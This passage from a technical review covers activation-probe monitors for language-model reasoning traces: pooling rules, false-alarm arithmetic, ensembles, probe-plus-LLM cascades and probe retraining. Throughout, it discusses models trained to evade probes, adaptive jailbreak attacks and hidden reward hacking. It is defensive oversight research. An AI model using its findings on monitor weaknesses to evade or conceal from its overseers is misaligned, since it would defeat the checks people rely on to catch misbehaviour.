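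Researchers would have to take the final-token and mean activations from the same traces, before and after the same pressure, to compare the two features properly. They should group the results by trace length and by where in the trace the misbehaviour occurred. They should also average the reasoning and the answer separately, because their activations can be less similar when a model cheats.

Averaging over more tokens may also make features less informative when the probe runs on a frozen copy of the original model, which reads text written by the trained model. When Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-14B read text by a different model, OLMo3-7B-Think, averaging more tokens improved the representation at first and then made it worse. They suggest that later passages contradicted what Qwen3 had learned, such as one in which OLMo3 placed a Dublin power station in Canada. A model and its retrained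 version will usually be more alike than these two, but operators who rely on a frozen copy should check that its averages remain informative as the trained model's writing changes.

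## Maximum, attention-weighted and per-step features

Averaging scores over a whole trace dilutes a short signal. A monitor can preserve the signal by taking the highest score in the trace, learning which tokens to weight more heavily, or scoring each reasoning step separately. With all three methods, a few high-scoring tokens can flag a trace. Harmless traces also contain some of these tokens, and longer traces contain more.

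### How false alarms add up

Suppose a probe scores every step of a trace, and a harmless step has a probability p of exceeding the threshold. A harmless trace with T steps escapes a flag only if all T steps stay below the threshold. If the steps are independent, the chance of a false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

With p = 0.001 and T = 1,000, this comes to 63%. Keeping it to 1% requires a p of about 1 in 100,000.

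Neighbouring steps are rarely independent, because they share a topic and each activation draws on the text before it. This correlation concentrates false alarms in fewer traces. If scores rose and fell together in blocks of 20 steps, 1,000 steps would behave like 50 independent ones, and a per-step false-alarm rate of p = 0.001 would produce false alarms in about 5% of harmless traces. If all the steps in a trace scored alike, the per-trace rate would equal p. Whatever the correlation, the per-trace rate can't exceed T × p, where T is the number of steps, so a per-step rate of 1 in 100,000 always keeps it at or below 1% for 1,000 steps. That may be far stricter than necessary, which lowers recall.

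An operator can set the threshold without estimating how correlated the step scores are, by running the probe on harmless traces, recording the highest score in each, and choosing the value that 1% of those maxima exceed. The harmless traces must be as long as the ones being monitored. If step scores were independent, a threshold that flags 1% of 500-step traces would flag almost 10% of 5,000-step traces.

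The next table shows how this affects recall, using invented scores. Harmless steps have independent, normally distributed scores, and each threshold gives a 1% FPR per trace. In one kind of bad trace, a single step scores five standard deviations higher than it otherwise would. In the other, every step scores 0.3 standard deviations higher.

| Steps in the trace | One step much higher: maximum | One step much higher: mean | All steps slightly higher: maximum | All steps slightly higher: mean |
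|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 3% | 3% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 2% | 4% | Nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 1% | 4% | Nearly 100% |

As the trace becomes a hundred times longer, the maximum's threshold rises only from 3.7 to 4.8 standard deviations, so its recall falls slowly. But it almost always misses weak evidence that runs through the whole trace. Its recall would also be lower than the table shows if harmless traces contained occasional extreme scores, which would raise the threshold much further.

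### Harmless words that score high

Such extreme scores are common in technical text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* examined probes that detect requests about chemical and biological weapons. The existing probes often relied on a few high-scoring tokens, so they raised false alarms when sensitive terms appeared in harmless conversations. Training on plenty of harmless technical text had not solved the problem.

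A monitor's overall false positive rate can look acceptable even when the errors are concentrated in one group of users. Suppose specialists such as chemists account for 2% of all harmless conversations. If a monitor flags 30% of their conversations and 0.4% of everyone else's, its overall rate is about 1%, but the specialists would find the system unusable.

One remedy is to count text as harmful only when there is a run of consecutive high-scoring tokens. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) does this by averaging scores over a sliding window during training. Its training objective also penalises confident false alarms heavily, because a single flag in that system blocks everything that follows.

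Requiring two flagged steps in a row helps less when false alarms are correlated across steps. With 1,000 steps and a false alarm probability of p = 0.001 per step, this rule lowers the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the trace from 63% to about 0.1% if the steps are independent. If every false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing into the next step, the chance drops only from about 39% to 22%. The second case is probably more realistic, because a misleading word also affects the activations after it.

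*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows. During training, it penalises uneven scores in harmless conversations. The method increased recall at a 1% false-positive rate by about 36% relative to earlier probes that score text as it appears. Applying the penalty to harmful conversations as well often made detection worse, since their evidence can come from several separate passages.

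The paper explains the gain partly by saying that the eight windows require several pieces of evidence. This is doubtful because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so a single extreme token could raise all eight. In the chemical tests, replacing the earlier weighting with the eight-window average improved the main score by only one to two points, and on one of the three models the results varied by almost three points between runs. Long expert discussions still caused false alarms because they produce high scores over many windows. The researchers did not test attackers who knew about the probe and adapted to it.

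### When picking out tokens helps

Without any pressure on the probe, the best pooling rule depends on how the evidence is spread through the text. McKenzie and colleagues found that attention-weighted, softmax and mean probes detected high-stakes conversations best, with only small differences between them. Probes using the maximum or the maximum of rolling means came close only on a set of medical dialogues. The researchers suggest that a few specific words may determine the stakes in those dialogues, whereas elsewhere the whole conversation matters.

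In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), max pooling detected false statements in long answers by Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, better than mean pooling did. Its lead in AUROC grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points when the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. This is consistent with dilution, since a single invented fact takes up less of a longer answer.

An attention probe could in principle handle both spread-out and concentrated evidence, but it has to learn from examples how widely to spread its weights. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, the mean probe did best when training data was scarce, and the attention and softmax probes outperformed it only with more data.

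*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that an attention probe was consistently worse than a mean-pooled linear probe at predicting a safety classifier's labels. This was partly because one label was much rarer than the other, so the probe had few examples of the tokens it should attend to. Balancing the labels helped considerably, but the attention probe was still worse on long answers. An operator with only a few dozen confirmed cases of reward hacking could easily have the same problem.

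### What happened on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained probes for Gemini on short prompts and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, which they made by surrounding a request with code from public repositories. Training directly on such long prompts was possible but cost 22 times as much, so they looked for pooling rules that would carry over from short prompts to long ones.

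A plain attention-weighted average works poorly on prompts much longer than those the probe was trained on, because its weights always add up to 1. If a harmful request has 50 tokens, each with 150 times the weight of an ordinary token, it receives 89% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but less than 1% in a prompt of 900,000. To receive half of the weight in the longer prompt, each of its tokens would need about 18,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, and training on short prompts doesn't teach the probe to make such a large distinction.

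Kramár and colleagues found that their attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks and flagged none of the long harmless prompts. These errors fit dilution better than "overtriggering", which is how they describe the probe's problem. Overtriggering means too many false alarms on long inputs, and it can happen if a few harmless tokens attract large weights and also score high.

The MultiMax probe uses only the highest-scoring token for each of its learned directions, so adding harmless text can't lower the score. But each added token is another chance of a false alarm. The highest scores for different directions can also come from unrelated parts of the prompt, and the probe adds them together.

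The maximum of rolling means is a compromise. Within each ten-token window, a harmful token shares attention weight with only nine others, however long the prompt is. A single misleading token with a large enough attention weight can still dominate its window's mean, so this method smooths less than a plain average of ten scores.

| Probe | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Adaptive attacks missed |
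|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.2% | 1.3% | 35.5% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 44.8% |
| MultiMax with 20 directions | 82.1% | 0.0% | 38.5% |
| Rolling means | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Trained with rolling means, used with MultiMax | 1.9% | 1.7% | 23.0% |

The rows have different false positive rates. Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold for each probe on separate validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The validation data contained no long prompts, so the thresholds don't account for the extra false alarms that long prompts cause. A higher threshold would have reduced MultiMax's false alarms but made it miss more attacks.

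Even the better results required very few errors per token. If windows were independent, flagging 1.2% of prompts with 900,000 tokens would mean fewer than one false alarm in 70 million windows. The 82% for MultiMax with 20 directions shows how badly a maximum can fail over that many windows of harmless text. But results for some MultiMax versions varied widely with the random starting point of training, so the number of directions may not fully explain the 82%.

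Changing the pooling rule after training is also risky. A probe trained with attention weights but used with MultiMax flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. The similar mismatch in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, described earlier, lowered AUROC by up to 0.10. The change did work for the probe in the last row of the table, perhaps because it was trained with short windows and so learned to score individual passages.

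Kramár and colleagues selected the probe with rolling means for further work. The version in the last row had a slightly lower overall error, but its results were much less certain. The researchers conclude that their techniques do not substantially reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. The selected probe missed 42.5% of the adaptive attacks in their tests, hardly fewer than the plain attention probe.

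These probes score prompts, not reasoning traces. In the long attacks, existing code from repositories with related content surrounded the request. In a trace, the model writes the harmless and harmful steps as part of the same task, so their scores may be closer together, which would make a short harmful passage harder to detect. Reinforcement learning can also change the text of a model's traces, but not of the prompts it receives.

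### Cutting a trace into steps

Per-step scoring preserves short signals because each step has its own score, however long the trace is. It also lets a reviewer go straight to the suspicious passage. But it requires step boundaries, which reasoning models rarely mark.

*Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that most published work starts a new step at every blank line. Its own rule also requires the preceding text to end with a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. *ARBOR* (2026) describes work that divides traces at cue words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which can mark a change of approach. Li and colleagues combined line breaks, transition words and sentence endings, and their rules reached an F1 score of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect score.

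*Reasoning Jury* warns that a language model asked to split a trace into steps may divide the same trace differently each time and even alter the text. Altered text is a particular problem for a probe, because the probe reads activations at the tokens the original model wrote.

Training can change how often a model uses the blank lines that separate steps. If the model used half as many, the average step would be twice as long, and a probe that averages within steps would dilute short signals more. The false positive rate would also change, because each trace would have fewer steps. Fixed-length token windows avoid this dependence on formatting, although they can split a sentence in two.

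A single threshold may also be wrong for some steps. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* found that simple classifiers could distinguish the first step's activations from those of all other steps with over 99% accuracy at every layer of every model tested. A deception probe might therefore score harmless first steps consistently higher or lower than harmless later ones. An operator can check for this by plotting harmless scores against position in the trace, and correct for it by subtracting the usual harmless score at each position.

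Later steps may also matter less to the answer. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) introduced errors into individual steps and measured how far the model's confidence in the correct answer fell. Across three models, steps beyond the first 70 to 85% of the trace had little or negative effect. A monitor that keeps only the latest step's score may therefore be relying on text that no longer influences what the model does. The traces were short, with about six steps in the mathematics problems, so the percentage may not hold for long ones.

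The same experiments show that a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. On a task that required tracking nested brackets, a linear probe on Gemma-2-9B's activations at the ends of steps recovered the nesting depth with 82% accuracy, but the model answered none of the problems correctly. A high score for one step can likewise mean that the model represented a harmful option without acting on it.

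Separate step scores can still improve detection. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), step-level probes had an AUROC about 3 to 6 points higher than a global-mean baseline on the three models tested. All the methods learned from the same step-level labels, so the difference came from the feature rather than better training data.

### Following the score through a trace

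Reducing the step scores to one number discards their order. For example, a trace with the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 has the same maximum (0.8) and mean (0.46) as a trace with those scores in reverse. But the first may show reasoning that is moving towards misbehaviour, and the second may show reasoning that considers misbehaviour early and then drops it.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues keep this information in probe trajectories, which give a score after every token. Scores computed from single tokens were too erratic for this, changing by an average of 0.26 between neighbouring tokens on a scale from 0 to 1. A running mean is smoother, but each new token changes it less as the trace grows.

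A running maximum of the scores has a different drawback, because it can never fall. Chrabąszcz and colleagues avoid this by taking maxima within the transformed activations before computing the score, so the score can fall when later text provides evidence against harm.

Pooling also made predictions more accurate. Across 28 combinations of model and training data, the average AUROC for predicting a harmful answer was 0.925 with max pooling, 0.913 with mean pooling and 0.720 with the last token alone. The last token did worst every time. Max pooling beat mean pooling in only 18 of the 28 cases, so the evidence for pooling is much stronger than the evidence for any particular pooling method.

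The researchers then trained a second classifier on the shape of the trajectory, including its slope, its volatility, its final value and how long it stayed high. They tested 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 where the original probe's AUROC was below 0.70, the second classifier raised it by 0.217 on average. There was little room for improvement where the original probe already worked well.

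Some of those gains look larger than they are. On the Aegis dataset, the original probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 0.307, worse than guessing, because it tended to rank harmful cases below harmless ones. Anyone with labelled Aegis examples could have reversed the score and obtained 0.693. The trajectory classifier trained on such examples reached 0.933, which should be compared with 0.693 rather than 0.307. Even without Aegis labels, a trajectory classifier reached 0.802, which suggests that the shape of the trajectory contained useful information of its own.

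How much an operator loses by keeping only one number per trace depends on the property being predicted. For harmful answers, the most useful features described where the trajectory ended, such as its last value and the ratio of that value to its peak, and two of the six feature groups were enough for the best performance. For mathematical errors, volatility mattered most, and accuracy kept improving as the researchers added groups. The first 5% of the trace was nearly enough to predict mathematical errors, while predictions of harmful answers improved with more of the trace.

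The second classifier also needs suitable training data. One trained on a set of competition problems lost 18.7 points of AUROC when applied to school mathematics, while one trained on school mathematics lost only 3.3 points on the competition problems. The cases that matter most for monitoring are those where a harmful answer followed a safe-looking trace. The trajectory classifier did better than the original probe in six of eight comparisons on these cases, but the differences were not statistically significant.

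A probe's estimates over a trace can also show where the reasoning went wrong. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a probe that is trained only on whether each trace ended well, but estimates the outcome after every step. The likely failure is the step where the estimate drops most from the previous one. If the estimates were 0.80, 0.78, 0.30 and 0.35, that would be the third step. A second probe in the paper predicts the failing step directly. It compares each step with the final one, so it can run only on finished traces, and its training examples must have the failing step labeled.

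All these trajectory tests used models that had not been trained against the probe. Reinforcement learning can change the length of traces and how they develop, so a classifier that relies on a trajectory's shape could fail even if the per-step scores remained accurate.

### Pooling rules under reinforcement learning

Gupta and Jenner used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 2.5 14B to give harmful answers without triggering a probe. After training, at a 1% false positive rate, the mean-pooled linear probe missed 82% of the harmful responses, the max-pooled linear probe missed 4.4% and the attention probe missed 1.8%.

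The gap between the mean and the other two is far too large to be a sampling error. The maximum and attention differ by about eight responses on 300 test prompts, which could be a sampling error. Each figure also comes from a separate training run that might have turned out differently with another random seed.

Some runs on other models cannot be used for the comparison because training ruined the answers. The max-pooled probe missed 100% of Llama 2 7B's responses, but those responses received the lowest possible grade, so this run, like the one with Llama 3 8B and the attention probe, shows neither evasion nor resistance. Among the runs with usable answers, the mean-pooled probe missed 59 to 82% of responses on three models. The max-pooled and attention probes each had two usable runs, and neither probe missed more than 6% of responses.

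The reward kept responses close to 200 tokens, which favours the maximum. If token scores are independent and normally distributed, a 1% FPR requires a threshold 3.9 standard deviations above the harmless average for 200 tokens and 4.6 for 4,000. That increase alone is modest, but longer text also contains more misleading words. An attention probe trained on short answers is subject to the dilution that Kramár and colleagues measured on long prompts. Both probes' low miss rates may therefore not hold for a trace of several thousand tokens, even before anyone applies pressure.

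The models also produced no reasoning traces. Much of the text in a harmful answer can carry evidence of harm, so many different parts of it could push the maximum score above the threshold. A decision to cheat on a coding task, however, may take up only one sentence of a long trace. If training changed how the model wrote that sentence, the rest of the trace might contain nothing that scores above the threshold. Gupta and Jenner suggest testing larger models, much longer training and less clear-cut properties such as lying.

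On a model trained only against the mean-pooled linear probe, other probes that averaged over tokens also failed to detect the harmful answers, but the max-pooled and attention probes still detected them.

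## Combining probes across positions, layers and methods

Some of Gupta and Jenner's probes still worked on a model that had learned to evade another probe, so an operator could run several as an ensemble, with some catching what others miss. An ensemble helps only if its probes miss different cases, and evasion pressure tends to favour the cases that all of them miss.

| Members differ in | Example | What they still share |
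|---|---|---|
| Token position | Probes at the end of the prompt, midway through the trace and at its end | The model, the layer and usually the training data |
| Layer | Probes on the same tokens at layers 10, 20 and 30 | The text and much of the residual stream |
| Architecture | A mean-pooled linear probe and an attention probe | The activations |
| Random seed | Copies of one probe, trained from different random starting points | Everything except the starting point |
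| Type of monitor | An activation probe and a language model that reads the text | The text |

An operator also needs a rule for combining the members' results into one decision. An any-flag rule requires a flag from at least one member, while a majority rule requires flags from more than half. An averaging rule compares the members' mean score with a threshold, and can give more weight to the better members.

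### What three probes can add

Suppose three probes each miss 20% of bad cases, and a case is flagged if any probe flags it. If the probes' errors are independent, all three miss 0.2³, or 0.8%, of bad cases. If they all miss the same cases, the combination still misses 20%, and the second and third probes catch no additional bad cases.

The probes in most real ensembles probably share some of their misses but not all. Suppose 10% of bad cases fool all three probes, and each probe independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each probe then misses 20% overall, and the ensemble misses 10.1%, more than twelve times the 0.8% expected if all misses were independent. Adding more probes with the same blind spot can't bring that below 10%. An operator should therefore measure how often all the probes miss the same case, because their separate recall figures don't show it.

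False alarms also add up. Three probes with a false positive rate of 1% each will together flag up to 3% of harmless cases, or 2.97% if their false alarms are independent. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each probe has to run at about 0.33%, which lowers its recall. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread for harmless and bad cases, a probe with 80% recall at a 1% false positive rate has only 68% recall at 0.33%. Three independent probes would then miss 3.4% of bad cases instead of 0.8%.

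Adding probes can make a monitor worse. If three probes miss the same bad cases but raise false alarms on different harmless ones, the ensemble's recall is 68%, compared with 80% for a single probe that uses the whole 1% false-alarm allowance.

The best combining rule depends on how many probes still work. The next table uses the same invented probes with independent scores, and each rule flags 1% of harmless cases. A failed probe scores bad cases the same way it scores harmless ones.

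| Members still working | Recall, any flag | Recall, majority | Recall, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| 1 | 68% | 11% | 31% |
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Averaging does best while all the probes work, because independent errors partly cancel out. When only one probe still works, the any-flag rule does much better than the others. An operator who fears that evasion will defeat most of the probes should therefore prefer the any-flag rule, even though it has slightly lower recall in normal use.

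Averaging can also let one extreme score outweigh all the others, a weakness that Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) describe for image classifiers in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. If three probes give raw scores of 2, 2 and −10, the mean is −2, which is below a threshold of 0 although two of the scores are well above it. Applying the logistic function before averaging limits the influence of an extreme score. The scores become 0.88, 0.88 and almost 0, and their mean of 0.59 is above the equivalent threshold of 0.5.

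Fort and Lakshminarayanan instead rescale the members' scores and take the median or the kth highest. They tested the median on ten image classifiers that were each easy to fool. At one attack strength, it classified 17 times as many attacked images correctly as ordinary averaging did. For a monitor with three probes, however, the median is above the threshold exactly when at least two scores are, so it has the same weakness as the majority rule when two probes fail.

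### How pressure makes errors coincide

If the reward includes a penalty whenever any probe in the ensemble raises a flag, a cheating model can avoid the penalty only with responses that every probe misses. Training makes those responses more common, so the probes' errors coincide on the trained model's responses, even if they were nearly independent on the original model's.

The earlier formula for training with a KL penalty, exp(ΔR/β), gives a rough idea of how much protection an ensemble offers. If the model keeps cheating, a single probe that misses 20% of cheats will miss 90% once training has raised the odds of a cheat going undetected by a factor of 36, which takes a ΔR/β of 3.6. For an ensemble that misses 0.8% at the start, the factor is about 1,100 and ΔR/β has to be 7.0. The ensemble makes undetected cheats 25 times rarer at the start, but only about doubles the training pressure,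 ΔR/β, needed to reach 90%.

That calculation ignores the possibility that the model learns to do the task honestly, and an ensemble may help most by making this more likely. If one cheat in five goes undetected, training will soon reinforce some of them. If only one in 125 does, the model may learn to do the task honestly before it has sampled many undetected cheats. This fits Cundy and Gleave's finding that models trained with a high-recall detector mostly became honest. An ensemble offers less protection when cheating is the only way to earn the task reward.

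Pressure on a single probe can also defeat probes that never influenced the reward, if they share its weaknesses. *TREND* (2020) studied this in image classifiers, where an image that fools one network often fools others. It measured how readily such images transferred between networks and found that combining networks with low transfer gave more robust ensembles. An operator can apply the same idea to probes by collecting cases that one probe misses and measuring the others' recall on them. A probe that catches many of these cases is a more useful addition than one that only has a high AUROC on ordinary data.

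Giving the probes different weights is not enough to make the combination harder to evade. Gupta and Jenner found that adding linear probes with mutually perpendicular directions did not significantly help against models that had learned to evade a mean-pooled linear probe. Probes with perpendicular directions can still respond to the same features of a text, so their scores can be correlated.

Probes that differ only in their random seed have even more in common. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs with 100 random seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. On average, this lowered the weighted test error by 0.8 percentage points compared with a typical seed. Architecture mattered far more, with a typical error of 2.5% for the best design and 6.4% for the mean-pooled linear probe. Because they selected one seed instead of combining several, their results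 don't show whether averaging over seeds would help, though it would at least reduce the risk of deploying a probe from a bad seed.

### Evidence from layers

Because of the residual stream, neighbouring layers have much of their activations in common. Layers that are further apart may contribute more distinct information.

Estimates of the benefit of combining probes vary when there is no evasion pressure. The multi-layer probe of Chrabąszcz and colleagues matched or slightly outperformed a single-layer probe. Its main advantage was that the operator no longer has to test every layer to find the best one.

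*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, reports a larger gain. The researchers tested probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get Claude to reveal dangerous information on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. A probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of the attacks, at a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Probes that read fewer layers did consistently worse.

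That design is a single linear probe on the joined activations of all L layers. Its score is nevertheless a sum of layer scores:

score = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + w_L·x_L + b

A single probe on several layers' activations works like an averaging ensemble whose members are trained together. The weights on one layer can therefore compensate for errors on another, which separately trained probes can't do. As with any average, a change in one layer's activations can lower the total score.

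*Neural Chameleons* (2025) tested probe ensembles against a model trained to evade activation probes. Ensembles over four and eight layers held up better than single probes, but they still lost recall.

Work on images suggests one reason for this. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack made a network classify a dog as a car, its intermediate layers still mostly predicted a dog. But when Bailey and colleagues tested 52 layer probes on an image classifier, an attack aimed at the probes fooled them at far more layers than an ordinary attack did. Checking whether layers agree is therefore useful against attackers who ignore the probes, but much less useful against those who target them. Unlike text, images also let an attacker make tiny continuous changes to every pixel.

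### A probe backed by a language model

Two probes on the same model have more in common with each other than a probe has with a separate language model that reads the text. Running a language model on every case takes a lot of compute, so operators often use a cascade, in which the probe scores every case and the language model is run on only some. McKenzie and colleagues describe their 2025 paper as the first to combine activation probes with language model monitors in this way.

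Kramár and colleagues built a cascade to screen prompts to Gemini. It flags a prompt if the probe's score is above an upper threshold and lets it through if the score is below a lower one. Scores between the two are inconclusive, so a language model classifies those prompts. In the best setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash classified about 8% of prompts, although an appendix to the paper gives the share as about 3%.

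To find the thresholds, the researchers started from a system in which the language model judged every prompt. They sorted the prompts by probe score and handed them over to the probe from both ends of the list, beginning with those that added the least error for each language model call saved. Sometimes this reduced the error, because the probe was right where the language model was wrong. The two monitors had quite different strengths:

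| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless cybersecurity questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Published jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Adaptive attacks missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

A cascade achieved a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving is better established than the reduction in error.

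The evidence about adaptive pressure is weaker. The adaptive attacks made up one of nine fixed test sets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each attack in a single attempt, without learning from earlier failures on the same request. The paper reports one weighted error for the cascade over all nine sets, so we can't tell from it how many adaptive attacks the cascade missed. The paper also studied only prompts and didn't train a model against the cascade.

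A cascade of this kind can't correct the probe's confident mistakes. If 30% of attacks score below the lower threshold, they never reach the language model, so the cascade's recall can't exceed 70% however good that model is. An operator can monitor this by also sending the language model a small random sample of low-scoring cases. If it starts detecting attacks in that sample, the probe is probably losing recall.

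Randomness is riskier when it decides whether a request gets through. An operator could hit an exact cost target by switching at random between two pairs of thresholds, but Kramár and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this by repeating a request until they got a favourable result. An extra random check doesn't have this drawback, because it can only add scrutiny.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's cascade for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which combines the probe's score with the language model's instead of letting the language model overrule the probe. The probe sends suspicious exchanges to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier, and the final score is a weighted average of the two (55% probe, 45% classifier). In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for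 refusal. The probe's threshold can be low because sending an exchange to the classifier uses more computation but doesn't affect the user.

The paper gives some direct evidence that different kinds of monitors complement each other. On its fixed set of attacks, averaging the scores of a probe and a small language model classifier let through fewer attacks than using either alone, and did better than combining two language model classifiers. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and the small classifier's scores was lower than the correlation between the two classifiers' scores.

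These results call for some caution because the researchers chose the weights that worked best on the test set, though equal weights did almost as well. The rank correlation also covers the whole range of scores, so two monitors could rank easy cases differently and still miss the same attacks. An operator mostly needs to know how often both monitors miss the same attack at a strict threshold.

Anthropic also had people attack the finished system and adapt their attacks to it. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. An earlier cascade without a probe had five in 569,000 attempts. The rate per thousand attempts was 0.005 for the new system and 0.009 for the earlier one, but a single discovery is consistent with a true rate anywhere from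 about 0.0001 to 0.028. Because of this uncertainty, and because the two systems protected different Claude models, the test can't show that adding the probe made the system more robust. It does show that a system that needs much less compute withstood a serious effort by human attackers. It didn't test what happens when a model is trained against the monitor.

A single monitor model can also supply two members of an ensemble, its written verdict and a probe on its activations. Shiromani and Richter found that such a probe separated disguised reward hacks from honest work much better than the verdict did. They link the difference to an effect that Parrack and colleagues reported in 2025, whose cause is still unclear. Combining the verdict and the probe would add little computation, but both depend on the same text, so both could fail if training removed the evidence of a hack from the trace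 and the commands.

### Ensembles across positions

No published study appears to have trained separate probes at several positions of a reasoning trace, combined them, and tested the combination under evasion pressure. The closest work is the trajectory classifier of Chrabąszcz and colleagues, which improved weak probes by combining the scores that a single probe gave along the trace. The researchers did not apply evasion pressure.

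Pooling a probe's scores across tokens gives indirect evidence about combining probes across positions. Taking the mean score is an averaging rule, and taking the maximum is an any-flag rule. In Gupta and Jenner's experiments, the maximum held up far better than the mean under reinforcement learning. This agrees with the earlier table, in which an any-flag rule can still work after most members have failed. But a pooled linear probe applies the same weights to every token, so these results don't show what separately trained members would add.

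Probes at single positions may also be too weak to be useful. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict the final answers of models including DeepSeek-R1 from their reasoning traces on multiple-choice questions. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance at any layer or position, while attention probes over the sequence succeeded. The paper attributes this to the signal appearing at particular tokens, which differ from trace to trace. If two of three members are near chance, the ensemble does worse than its one good probe would alone, like the ensemble in the table with a single working member. Members that each pool over a section of the trace, such as its first, middle or last third, are therefore more promising than members that each read one token.

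Probes probably vary more across positions than across layers. A typing error, for example, mostly affects nearby positions, whereas all the layers at a token process the same text. The kind of pressure also differs by position. Under reinforcement learning, a probe at the end of the prompt is exposed to drift in the activations but not to changes in the model's wording. Users can influence it more directly, because they write the prompt. It also can't replace the probes on the trace, because the model may not decide to cheat until it is reasoning.

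However, activations at later tokens draw on earlier ones, and training can change the style of an entire trace. Probes in the ensemble that all relied on the same incriminating words would then fail together.

A test could distinguish these possibilities by comparing a control model with one trained against a single probe and one trained against the whole ensemble. For each model, researchers would compare the ensemble's recall with that of its best probe at the same overall false positive rate, and measure how often all the probes missed the same trace.

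If the other probes in the ensemble still worked after pressure on one of them, the operator could keep some out of the reward and use them as held-out probes. If the others failed too, the probes would share a weakness despite their different positions. The model trained against the whole ensemble would be the harder test, since the results on layers suggest that a combination can resist pressure on one probe and still lose much of its recall when the pressure targets every probe.

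## Retraining the probe and keeping the model readable

An operator whose probe has started to miss cases can update the probe, or train the model so that its activations keep the signal the probe detects. Updating the probe takes little compute and doesn't affect users, but it requires someone to find the missed cases. Training the model takes more compute and can make it perform worse on its tasks, though it might also help with cases that nobody has found.

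### The retraining loop

Retraining a probe in response to evasion takes five steps:

1. Collect cases that the probe missed, from random checks of unflagged traces, slower monitors, user reports and the operator's own test attacks.
2. Label them from the trace, the answer and the model's actions, without looking at the probe's score.
3. Retrain the probe on these cases together with the earlier examples, and add harmless examples that resemble the new cases.
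4. Reset the threshold on fresh harmless outputs from the current model.
5. Test the new probe on kinds of cases that the retraining left out.

Collecting missed cases is usually the hardest part of retraining. Suppose one trace in 1,000 is bad and the probe catches 90% of the bad ones. Then only about one in 10,000 unflagged traces is bad, and a team checking them at random would have to read about 500,000 to find 50 missed cases. Reading the traces that scored just below the threshold is faster, but it mostly finds bad traces that the probe almost caught. Successful evasion can produce scores far below the threshold, so the team also has to check some traces at random.

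The harmless examples matter because if every new bad case comes from one application, the probe may simply learn to flag that application. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examines this problem in probes that look for instructions planted in the text a model reads. In applications absent from training, a standard probe flagged a median of 70% of the clean counterparts of attacked conversations and 94% of harmless look-alikes. A probe trained with such harmless examples flagged 6% and 10%. The improvement came from the data, since the same classifier trained on standard data still flagged most of these harmless examples. The new probe caught 82% of successful attacks in new applications, about the same as the standard probe's 80%.

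Splitting the collected cases at random makes the final test too easy, because near copies of the same case end up in both the training and test sets. If the missed cases come from five coding tasks, the operator can instead retrain the probe on four and test it on the fifth.

### Known cases and new ones

Retraining can help a probe catch the kinds of cases added to its training data, but the probe can still miss others. In a preliminary test by Gupta and Jenner, adding missed cases to a probe's training data improved its recall on cases of that kind, and the improvement levelled off once those cases made up 5% of the data. Over 70 rounds of attack and retraining, the harmfulness probes of Bailey and colleagues did well on all earlier attacks but still missed the next one. In *Neural Chameleons*, mean-pooled probes were fitted after a model had learned to conceal, but without concealed cases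 in their training data. Their recall at a 1% false positive rate still fell on concealed cases.

These results are compatible because a probe learns from its training examples. Gupta and Jenner tested on the kind of case they had added to the training set. In the 70-round experiment, each new attack came after the latest retraining, so the probe had no examples of it. The probes in *Neural Chameleons* had no examples of concealment. The 5% figure suggests that a probe needs few examples of a known kind, perhaps 50 in a training set of 1,000, but it doesn't show how many other kinds exist.

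An operator can estimate performance on new cases by running the current probe on each new batch before retraining on it. If the probe catches only 30% of the new cases in every round, retraining is fixing past misses without making the probe better at catching new cases. The batch has to come from a source that doesn't depend on the probe, such as test attacks, because a batch of cases the probe missed would always give a recall of zero.

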